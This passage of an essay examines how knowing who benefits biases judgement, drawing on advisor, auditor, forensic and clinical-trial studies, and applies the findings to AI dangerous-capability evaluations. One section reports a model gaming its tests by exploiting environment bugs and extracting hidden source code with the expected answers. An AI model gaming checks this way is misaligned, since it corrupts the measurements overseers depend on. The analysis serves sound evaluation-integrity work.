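An even split could mean that advisors did not care and picked at random. The researchers therefore made one of the orders cost 5 cents, a third of the commission. In one group, 41 per cent gave up the money to see the commission first. In a separate group, 30 per cent gave it up to see the evidence first. If the two groups were alike, about seven in ten advisors cared enough about the order to pay for it.

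The advisors' explanations support this reading. Among those who wanted the evidence first, 41 per cent of the general sample and 53 per cent of the professionals said they wanted to limit bias. Among those who wanted the commission first, only 5 and 7 per cent gave that reason, while 36 per cent in both samples mentioned an interest in the commission. Advisors who acted more selfishly in a separate task were also modestly more likely to want the commission first, with a one-standard-deviation increase in selfishness raising the probability by about 3 percentage points.

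### Separating the person from the order

Advisors who ask to see the commission first may give worse advice because of the order or because of the kind of people they are. To separate these explanations, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia gave each advisor the preferred order with 75 per cent probability and the opposite order otherwise.

Among advisors who got the order they wanted, those who chose to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that carried it than those who chose to see the evidence first. There was no such gap among advisors who got the opposite order.

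The order still had an effect in that group, even though there was no gap. Advisors who had wanted to see the commission first saw the evidence first, which made them less biased, while those who had wanted the evidence first saw the commission first, which made them more biased. These two changes cancelled out the difference between the two kinds of advisors.

Among advisors who wanted to see the commission first, those who got their wish recommended the product that paid the commission about 10 points more often than those who didn't. Among advisors who wanted to see the evidence first, those who got their wish recommended it about 9 points less often. The order therefore accounts for roughly half of the 19-to-20-point gap, and differences between the people account for the rest. The order's effect is smaller here than the 17 points in NoChoice, but it comes from a much larger sample and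 is within the earlier result's margin of error.

Seeing the commission first increased bias even among advisors who had deliberately asked for that order, which makes biased advice easier. Knowing about this effect does not seem to protect people from it, although philosophers such as Alfred Mele have argued that people who set out to deceive themselves may fail because they know what they are doing.

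Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020), in *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?*, an earlier version of the same paper, stress that among advisors who wanted to judge the evidence before seeing the commission, those who saw the commission first gave more biased advice than those who saw the evidence first. An evaluator who wants to be impartial may therefore still need a colleague to withhold the sales figures.

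### Profit, curiosity and complete blinding

In another experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia varied the size of the commission while leaving the client's payments unchanged. Seeing the commission first always cost advisors 5 cents. Of the advisors, 13 per cent paid when the commission was 1 cent, 41 per cent when it was 15 cents and 44 per cent when it was 30 cents.

The steep fall at 1 cent suggests that many advisors wanted the early information because it could help them earn money. Nobody could profit by paying 5 cents to learn about a 1-cent commission, so the 13 per cent who still did so were probably curious or confused. The small and statistically insignificant rise at 30 cents is harder to interpret. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that advisors feel less conflicted when the commission is larger, which would reduce their need for a convenient belief.

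Curiosity influences people more in other settings. In an experiment in *Blinding curiosity* (Fath, Larrick and Soll, 2018), people rated the attractiveness of paintings and could choose whether to learn the name of one artist. About 60 per cent chose to learn it, though they had no commission to earn, and they gave more favourably biased ratings when the name turned out to be famous. *Exploring Preferences for ‘Blinding’ One’s Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) reports that people often choose to see potentially biasing information even though they acknowledge that they should not. Encouraging them to reflect before choosing made them more willing to go without it. *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance*, a review by Fath, Zhang and Larrick (2025), adds that people misjudge how useful such information is. An evaluator who asks about a launch may therefore have no plan to favour it,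 and may sincerely think that knowing will improve the test.

In a separate task, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also offered 1,484 of their advisors complete blinding. Blinding keeps information from an evaluator so that it cannot influence the judgement. Advisors who accepted would learn which product paid them only after making their recommendation, rather than just before it, as in the main task.

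Of those who had wanted the evidence first, 54.5 per cent accepted the stronger protection of blinding, compared with 31 per cent of those who had wanted the commission first. The gap supports the idea that many people who ask for the evidence first are trying to guard against their own bias. Still, a company could not reliably identify its most impartial evaluators by asking which order they prefer, because nearly half of the first group declined blinding and almost a third of the second accepted it.

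### Third parties who set the order for someone else

In the last experiment, 498 people chose the order in which an advisor would receive the information. They never saw the commission or the evidence themselves. About half earned 15 cents if the advisor recommended the product that carried the commission, and the rest earned the same amount if the advisor recommended the product that was better for the client.

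Among those who gained from a biased recommendation, 58 per cent had the advisor see the commission first, compared with 44 per cent of those who gained from good advice (p = 0.001). Some people therefore understand how the order affects another person's judgement and use it to increase their own pay.

Curiosity cannot explain this result, because the third parties would learn nothing either way. The 58 per cent is close to the share of ordinary advisors who wanted to see the commission first themselves, which suggests that curiosity was not the main reason for those advisors' choice.

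However, 42 per cent of the third parties who gained from a biased recommendation chose against their own interest and had the advisor see the evidence first. They may have cared about the client, or not realised that the order mattered. With only 15 cents at stake, they also had little reason to think hard about it.

Academic publishing offers a partial parallel. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cite research in which most reviewers supported hiding authors' names from reviewers, but few authors asked for this, especially at prestigious institutions. Authors at these institutions may expect their names to help them, although they could have other reasons for not asking.

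At an AI company, a product manager whose bonus depends on a launch is in much the same position as a third party who earns money from a biased recommendation. A manager who decides when evaluators learn that a customer is waiting can influence the result without changing the test or asking anyone to change a conclusion. The manager could do this by mentioning the customer at a planning meeting, perhaps without intending to apply pressure.

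Letting evaluators choose the order would not solve the problem, since about half of the advisors asked for the order that made them more biased. Someone who does not gain from a favourable result should control the timing instead, though such a person is harder to find in a company where most employees own shares. The company should settle the order before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which answer will be convenient to delay or reveal.

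## Where judgement enters a dangerous-capability test

In the lottery experiments, the order effect depended on advisors having something to interpret. Late disclosure can therefore help capability testing only if evaluators make choices on which reasonable colleagues could disagree. They make such choices throughout a test, from picking the tasks to wording the conclusion.

### Choosing the tasks

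Evaluators have to use judgement in choosing tasks, because a capability such as automating AI research covers many kinds of work and there is seldom one obviously correct set. Tasks that are too hard, or that need a skill the model happens to lack, tend to make it look less dangerous. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses AI models, used five tasks when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026. They included a constrained version of a competition in AI research and development and a set of exercises in conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). A model could do well on both and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run next.

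The choice of tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR later used an index of benchmark scores to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

A test is saturated once a model passes nearly all of its tasks. A high score then no longer distinguishes a model just below a threshold from one far above it. In *Claude Opus 5*, a blog review of that model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's tests), Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". A company whose tests are saturated can build harder tasks or rely more on its staff's impressions, which is faster.

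### Elicitation and stopping early

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer, so an evaluator can get a favourable result by stopping early. Suppose a model fails to break into a simulated network on the first day of testing. The evaluator can record the failure or spend another week on better prompts and tools. Either decision is defensible, since no amount of testing can prove that a model lacks a capability, but recording the failure takes less work and favours release.

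It is harder to make a model look too dangerous by accident than too safe, because careless prompting won't make a model complete a difficult attack. A false alarm usually needs some other fault, such as a task that is easier than the real attack, answers that the model saw in training, or a loophole in the scoring. Evaluators who report every number accurately may still check results unequally, searching for bugs after a surprisingly high score but paying less attention to a low score that everyone hoped for.

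Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sped up a computing task 427-fold using an experimental scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Evaluators who had not tried that scaffold might have reported a much smaller speed-up.

Another test of the same model measured whether it could choose the best moments for harmful actions. Anthropic acknowledged that its elicitation was too weak. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that this undermined the company's confidence in the result and that it had no alternative test. Outside evaluators also run short of time. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and called its evaluation preliminary.

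### The number of attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. When evaluators count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, the same model can look nearly incapable or nearly reliable depending on how many attempts they allow, and allowing fewer makes the result more favourable to release.

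The realistic number of attempts depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked, and can try again unless the defenders notice. A novice who asks for a laboratory protocol may be unable to pick out the one good answer among fifty, and testing each in the laboratory could take weeks. The formula also overstates the value of repetition when attempts are not independent, as when a model fails every time because it lacks an essential piece of knowledge.

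A short run of failures is weak evidence of safety. A model with a 5 per cent success rate has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. After ten straight failures, an evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 26 per cent. Fifty straight failures lower that limit to about 6 per cent.

### Runs that fail or cheat

Some runs fail because a tool crashes or the model refuses to take part. If the evaluator counts these runs as failures, the model looks less dangerous than if the evaluator fixes the problem and repeats them. Cheating is harder to deal with, because the model appears to have succeeded.

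In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating. METR was estimating the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

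METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
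| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, and it gives the most favourable figure. On that figure, Transformer noted, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The method is easy to defend, because a model that finds the answer in hidden code hasn't shown that it can do the task. But exploiting software flaws is also an ability that cybersecurity tests look for, so an evaluator worried about cyberattacks could reasonably object to scoring it as a plain failure. Discarding the cheating runs avoids this objection but left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

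METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but it still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's standard rule predated the test and METR published all three estimates, so there is little reason to suspect that it chose a convenient one. A less forthcoming evaluator could have followed the same rule and published only the 11.3-hour estimate without saying anything false.

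### Grading written answers

Computers can score many coding tasks, but experts usually have to read and score plans for making a pathogen. A strict grader finds more errors in a plan, which makes the model look less dangerous.

*Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial of how much the model helped people write virology protocols. The protocols written with its help contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and none was complete. The average had been 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been less useful for this task, but chance, different participants or stricter grading could also produce a difference of that size.

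More than a dozen experts also rated how much Mythos Preview helped them, and the median was 2 out of 4. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that the model was a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. In a third exercise, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Requiring both conditions makes a finding of danger less likely than requiring only one, though a plan that is unlikely to succeed is arguably not much of a threat.

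### Comparing the evidence with a threshold

Two threshold findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rest on expert judgement, one of them about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to new ones. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying" in that model.

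The finding for Opus 5.5 therefore depends on an earlier judgement that Anthropic made "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, had already called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Evaluators must decide whether a weakness rules out serious danger, which would favour release, or whether a skilled user could work around it.

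Anthropic has also changed the thresholds it compares the evidence with. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for both AI research and new weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. The weapons threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help threat actors, and is now whether it can stand in for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and rests on the false assumption that a lack of world-class expertise is the only obstacle that matters.

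The other finding for Opus 5.5 was that it had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in Anthropic's policy:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

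Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers, and that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published about six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

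The choice of models affects such an estimate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the Opus 5.5 system card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR used Anthropic's benchmark index and got 1.9, which was higher because METR included data from unreleased models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for METR's figure ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold of 2 lies well inside it. The choice of baseline also matters. METR cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would make the recent speed-up look smaller.

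The result could also depend on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. METR estimated, very uncertainly, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its old level. The threshold has then been crossed if it requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is plausibly the main cause, but not if AI alone must have doubled it.

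Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, believes Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's evidence includes models that finished training after Anthropic's September finding, so it does not prove that the finding was wrong at the time. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work.

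### Staff surveys and disputed findings

Anthropic has asked its own staff when tests could not settle whether a model had crossed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 relied on expert judgement and internal surveys because benchmarks alone could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Three months later, the company surveyed 16 people for Opus 4.6.

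Someone has to decide what the answers mean. Suppose a model stays below the threshold if most respondents think it can't do a junior researcher's job. Four of the 16 could then think it can without changing the result, even though that view from four informed colleagues is a serious warning.

Questions about productivity are no easier to interpret. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

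These figures are not comparable with the policy's threshold of 2, because researchers' labour is only one ingredient of progress. Cotra estimates the relationship in two steps:

1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress.

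Under these assumptions, a twelvefold increase in labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and overall progress by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. The earlier sixfold figure speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0. Diminishing returns to research would lower both results. The survey could therefore support a result on either side of the threshold, even if the staff had estimated their own productivity correctly. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for a company.

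METR, an outside reviewer, has disputed Anthropic's reasoning twice this year. In May, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very low catastrophic risk from automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Specialists with access to much of the same evidence can evidently agree about the danger but reach different conclusions about a threshold.

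### Wording the conclusion

The last choice is how to describe the finding. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" sounds more reassuring than "we could not rule it out", yet both can be true of the same test. Anthropic's policy covers both expected and observed progress, but the summary of the Opus 5.5 card mentions only what the company's internal measures show. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. New data could explain some of the change, but the policy can count an expected crossing before anyone measures it.

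A summary can also make outside evidence sound stronger than it is. Anthropic wrote that findings from external testing of Opus 5.5 were consistent with its conclusion on AI research. METR wrote in its own summary of its tests that it had not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only Anthropic's might think METR had confirmed the conclusion.

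Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the new weapons threshold. Anthropic described it as a revision in its policy document but as a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. Readers can catch this kind of discrepancy when both documents are public. The tests themselves are harder to check because, according to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely reveals a test's exact conditions or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

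### How the steps compare with the lottery choices

The three versions of the lottery experiment give a rough way to sort these decisions into ones where either answer was defensible, ones where the right answer took work to find, and ones where the right answer was obvious.

| Decision in the test | Choice that favours release | Closest lottery choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard or poorly matched tasks | Either answer defensible |
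| Cheating runs | Count them as failures | Either answer defensible |
| Comparison with a verbal threshold | Treat remaining weaknesses as decisive | Either answer defensible |
| Wording | Report no evidence of danger | Either answer defensible |
| Elicitation | Stop early | Right answer takes work |
| Number of attempts | Allow few | Right answer takes work |
| Written answers | Grade strictly | Right answer takes work |
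| Comparison with a numerical threshold | None, once the score is final | Right answer plain |

Elicitation belongs in the middle group because the model has an actual level of ability that more effort would help reveal. Similarly, a laboratory protocol would either work or fail, but an expert has to read it closely to predict which. Most decisions in a capability test therefore resemble the first two lottery versions, where timing mattered, rather than the third.

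The analogy has an important limitation, because the researchers gave every advisor the same evidence, whereas evaluators decide how much to collect. The lottery experiments therefore could not measure the bias that comes from stopping early. Evaluators also make several decisions in succession, and small biases multiply. If weak elicitation, too few attempts and harsh grading each cut a model's measured success rate by a fifth, the final figure is about half what it should be (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

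### Tests that leave little to interpret

Some tests leave evaluators much less discretion. For example, a computer can record whether a model retrieves a hidden file from a simulated network. If the evaluators also set the rules in advance, they have little left to reinterpret. They could still falsify the result, but late disclosure would not prevent that.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI research because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That comparison leaves little to dispute about Sonnet 5, but it relies on Anthropic having judged Mythos 5 correctly.

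Fixed cut-off scores are less useful for the most capable models. Opus 4.6 passed the 300-fold mark on the speed-up task, but Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold for AI research. This did not necessarily break a rule. Anthropic designed such tests so that a low score could rule out the danger, while a high score meant only that it needed other evidence. That evidence included the staff survey. Having a scoring rule also did not give METR a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated too often.

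There is no published figure for the share of capability testing that leaves little to interpret. In the system cards discussed here, individual tasks are commonly scored automatically, especially in coding and cybersecurity. Automatic scoring settled the AI research question for Sonnet 5, which was less capable than models Anthropic had already assessed. The AI research findings for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 depended on judgement, as did the finding on new weapons for Opus 5.5. The premise that tests leave room for interpretation is therefore strongest for a developer's most capable models, whose release is also likely to matter most to its business.

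## Whether trained professionals show the same bias

The people who recommended lotteries and urns had no training in the task and no reputation to lose. Capability evaluators are trained and have reputations to protect, so the argument for disclosing late to them depends on its third premise, that the effect holds for professionals in their own work.

Research on forensic experts, auditors and doctors bears on this premise, but the main studies vary whether professionals know who is paying them or which answer is hoped for. Most of the research does not test whether it matters if they learn these things before or after they examine the evidence.

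### Forensic experts hired by one side

In some American states, a court can keep sexual offenders confined after their prison sentence ends if experts consider them dangerous enough. The prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the scores experts give offenders depend on who hired the experts.

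According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, researchers offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the relevant tests in exchange for agreeing to do some paid consulting. They then paid 108 experts to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored four offenders using genuine case records and two standard risk-assessment instruments.

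Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than did those who thought they were working for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* calls the effect "dramatic" and reports that it was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments. This resembles the lottery results, where early knowledge of the commission mattered only when advisors had something to interpret. Murrie likened the effect to recent evidence of bias in DNA and fingerprint analysis, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*.

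The experiment is strong evidence that training does not make people immune to this bias, because the experts were doing their usual work and believed that the case was real. But the researchers compared two partisan groups, so they could measure the difference between the groups but not how far either had moved from a neutral score. An expert hired by the prosecution also knows both who is paying and which score the prosecution would prefer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. All the experts knew their side before they scored anyone, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the timing of disclosure matters.

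An internal evaluator at an AI company is in a similar position to an expert witness who always works for the same side. But a court can also hear from an expert hired by the opponent, whereas a developer's evaluators have no opponent unless the company appoints one.

### Auditors and the firms that hire them

Auditors judge whether a company's accounts follow the rules, and that company has usually hired them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five hypothetical cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. They chose cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering buying into it.

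Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 8-point difference, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from less than 1 percentage point to about 15. Age and years of experience had no detectable effect on the answers, although the auditors were on average 29 years old with five years of experience.

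These auditors may have been unusually careful because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and because all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. On the other hand, the cases were hypothetical and nobody had to defend an answer. Some auditors may also have thought that an investor deserved a more cautious reading of the rules, in which case part of the gap reflects their view of the job rather than bias.

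Moore and colleagues also varied whether auditors worked out the correct accounting themselves before or after judging the company's version. The order made no significant difference. This did not test disclosure timing, because both groups knew who had hired them when they answered. But it suggests that writing down an independent conclusion first offers little protection against bias when people already know whom the result will please.

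#### Whether they believed their own answers

An auditor who approves doubtful accounts might privately disagree with the approval. Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out whether conflicts of interest also change private beliefs, this time with people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. All four read the same information about a company for sale.

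The agents first gave public advice on what the company was worth. They then wrote a private estimate that only the researchers would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of that figure.

| Average private estimate | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents |
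|---|---|---|
| Experiment varying how agents were paid | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Experiment varying how well agents knew their clients | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

The agents could have earned more by correcting for their bias, so most of them presumably believed their estimates. They knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. In the first of these experiments, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second, 57 per cent of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25 per cent of the estimates were.

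Financial incentives did not explain the bias. Some agents in the first experiment received a fixed $9, some received more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 of future business at the client's discretion. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. Every agent in the second experiment received a fixed $9, and the estimates were still biased. However, each experiment had only 56 agents divided among six combinations of role and condition, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

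If taking a side is enough to bias people, hiding the value of a contract from internal evaluators will leave much of their bias in place. But the agents had also just argued for their client's position, which may have changed their beliefs. Evaluators who have defended a model in planning meetings are more like these agents than evaluators who have only tested it are.

The paper has some errors in its statistics. It reports that auditors hired by the company also made more favourable valuations, with F = 4.07 and p = 0.081, but an F of 4.07 in a sample of that size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. The published averages and standard deviations fit the higher p-value better, so the difference in valuations is best treated as unproven. The figures for the approval rates are consistent with one another.

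### Medical assessors who know the treatment

In many clinical trials, someone has to judge whether a wound has healed or a patient has become less depressed. A blinded assessor does this without knowing which treatment the patient received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors both judged the same outcome. In most of these trials, both judged every patient, so differences between patients cannot explain much of the disagreement between the assessors.

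The team measured the disagreement in three steps:

1. The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it succeeded.
2. The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds with the comparison treatment. A figure below 1 favours the new treatment.
3. The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded assessors' odds ratio divided by the blinded assessors'. A figure below 1 means that the unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the new treatment.

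The average ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find about 0.51, making a modest benefit look large.

A few changed judgements were enough to produce this bias. In the 12 trials with enough data, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78 per cent of judgements. Across all the trials, reclassifying a median of 3 per cent of patients would have removed the difference in results. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors record 45 failures with the new treatment and 50 with the old one, giving an odds ratio of 0.82. If unblinded assessors count six of those 45 failures as successes, the odds ratio falls to 0.64.

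Experts who grade a model's laboratory protocols could change a result in the same way by being a little stricter about a few borderline answers. A developer could not rule this out by showing that its graders usually agree with outside graders, because the disagreements might all favour release.

#### Wishing and expecting

Assessors might be biased because they want the new treatment to work or because they expect it to. Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, as a rough measure of how much they wanted a good result. They found no significant association between involvement and bias (p = 0.60). With only 21 trials this is weak evidence, but it leaves open the possibility that expectation causes much of the bias. A capability evaluator may likewise expect a model to be safe because its predecessors were, regardless of what the evaluator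 knows about the launch.

An update by some of the same researchers provides weak evidence in the other direction. *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, gathered 66 trials with 9,451 patients and pooled direct results from 43 of them. Unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 29 per cent on average, and by 43 per cent in trials funded by industry. Commercial interest may therefore add to the bias, though industry-funded trials differ from others in many ways. The update expands the earlier collection of trials, so it is not an independent replication.

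### Why a larger study found no difference

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, a study known as MetaBLIND. The researchers behind the conflicting results overlap, since Hróbjartsson was one of MetaBLIND's leaders. The team compared blinded with unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which combine several trials of the same question. The part on assessors who made subjective judgements covered 397 trials, about half of them blinded.

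The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, so unblinded trials showed no larger treatment benefits than blinded ones on average. The ratio also did not clearly change with the subjectivity of the outcome. It was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes, 1.05 for moderately subjective ones and 1.10 for the most subjective, with wide margins of error. If unblinded assessors favoured new treatments more when they had more to interpret, the ratio should have fallen as subjectivity increased.

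*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, an earlier review, supports MetaBLIND's result. It combined four studies that also compared different trials and found an average of 1.01.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Ratio of odds ratios | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two assessments in the same trial | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
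| Salazar and colleagues | Two assessments in the same trial | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| Four studies in the earlier review | Different trials | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

The two methods can disagree because unblinded trials differ from blinded ones in other ways too. Some trials imitate ordinary medical practice by admitting a wide range of patients and doing little to control whether they take the treatment. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that such trials may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. If biased assessors lower the odds ratio by 15 per cent and looser conditions raise it by 18 per cent, the two effects cancel out (0.85 × 1.18 = 1.00). But other flaws in unblinded trials would usually make blinding look more important than it is, so this explanation is possible but unproven.

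Errors in classifying trials would also hide a real effect. Published papers often do not state clearly who was blinded, so the team had to infer it for many trials, for example by assuming that a placebo trial described as "double blind" had blinded assessors. Some assessors may also have guessed the treatment during the trial. Trials misclassified for either reason make the two groups look more alike.

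The choice of trials matters too. MetaBLIND could use only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials, which excludes fields where everyone uses blinding because they consider it essential. The trials with two sets of assessors are also unusual. Of the 21 in the first collection, 15 studied surgery or another procedure, and most had highly subjective outcomes. Researchers may also be more likely to arrange a second assessment when they already suspect bias.

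MetaBLIND and the update by Salazar and colleagues contradict each other less than their averages suggest, because an exaggeration of 8 to 14 per cent falls within the intervals of both.

The trials with two assessments are better suited to testing whether people judge the same evidence differently when they know the hoped-for answer, because they hold the evidence nearly constant. They are also closer to the situation of an evaluator grading a model's answers. MetaBLIND is a reason not to assume that the bias will be large in a new field. Moustgaard and her co-authors were surprised by their result, called for other researchers to repeat the study, and recommended that trials keep using blinding in the meantime.

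### Professions that control the order

Some forensic scientists and physicists go further than hiding information and control when people receive it.

A fingerprint from a crime scene is often smudged or incomplete. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's clear print may start to find its features in the smudge. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and his colleagues advocate a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and must document any later change to the original notes. Details irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, stay hidden for as long as possible. DNA analysts can likewise interpret a sample from the scene before they see the suspect's profile.

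This procedure resembles late disclosure because the examiner records a judgement before receiving information that could distort it. But it mostly delays evidence about the case rather than information about who benefits. An examiner in a police laboratory, for example, still knows which side employs the laboratory. The procedure also does not measure the bias it is meant to prevent, because it does not show what the same examiner would have concluded if they had received the information in the other order.

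Physicists use blind analysis, which hides the result until they have settled the method. They have to decide which data to discard and which corrections to apply, and they might stop looking for errors once the answer matches a theory or an earlier measurement. One solution is for a computer to add a secret number, c, to every result it displays. The physicists can still see how much a correction changes the answer, because the secret number cancels out:

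(x₂ + c) − (x₁ + c) = x₂ − x₁

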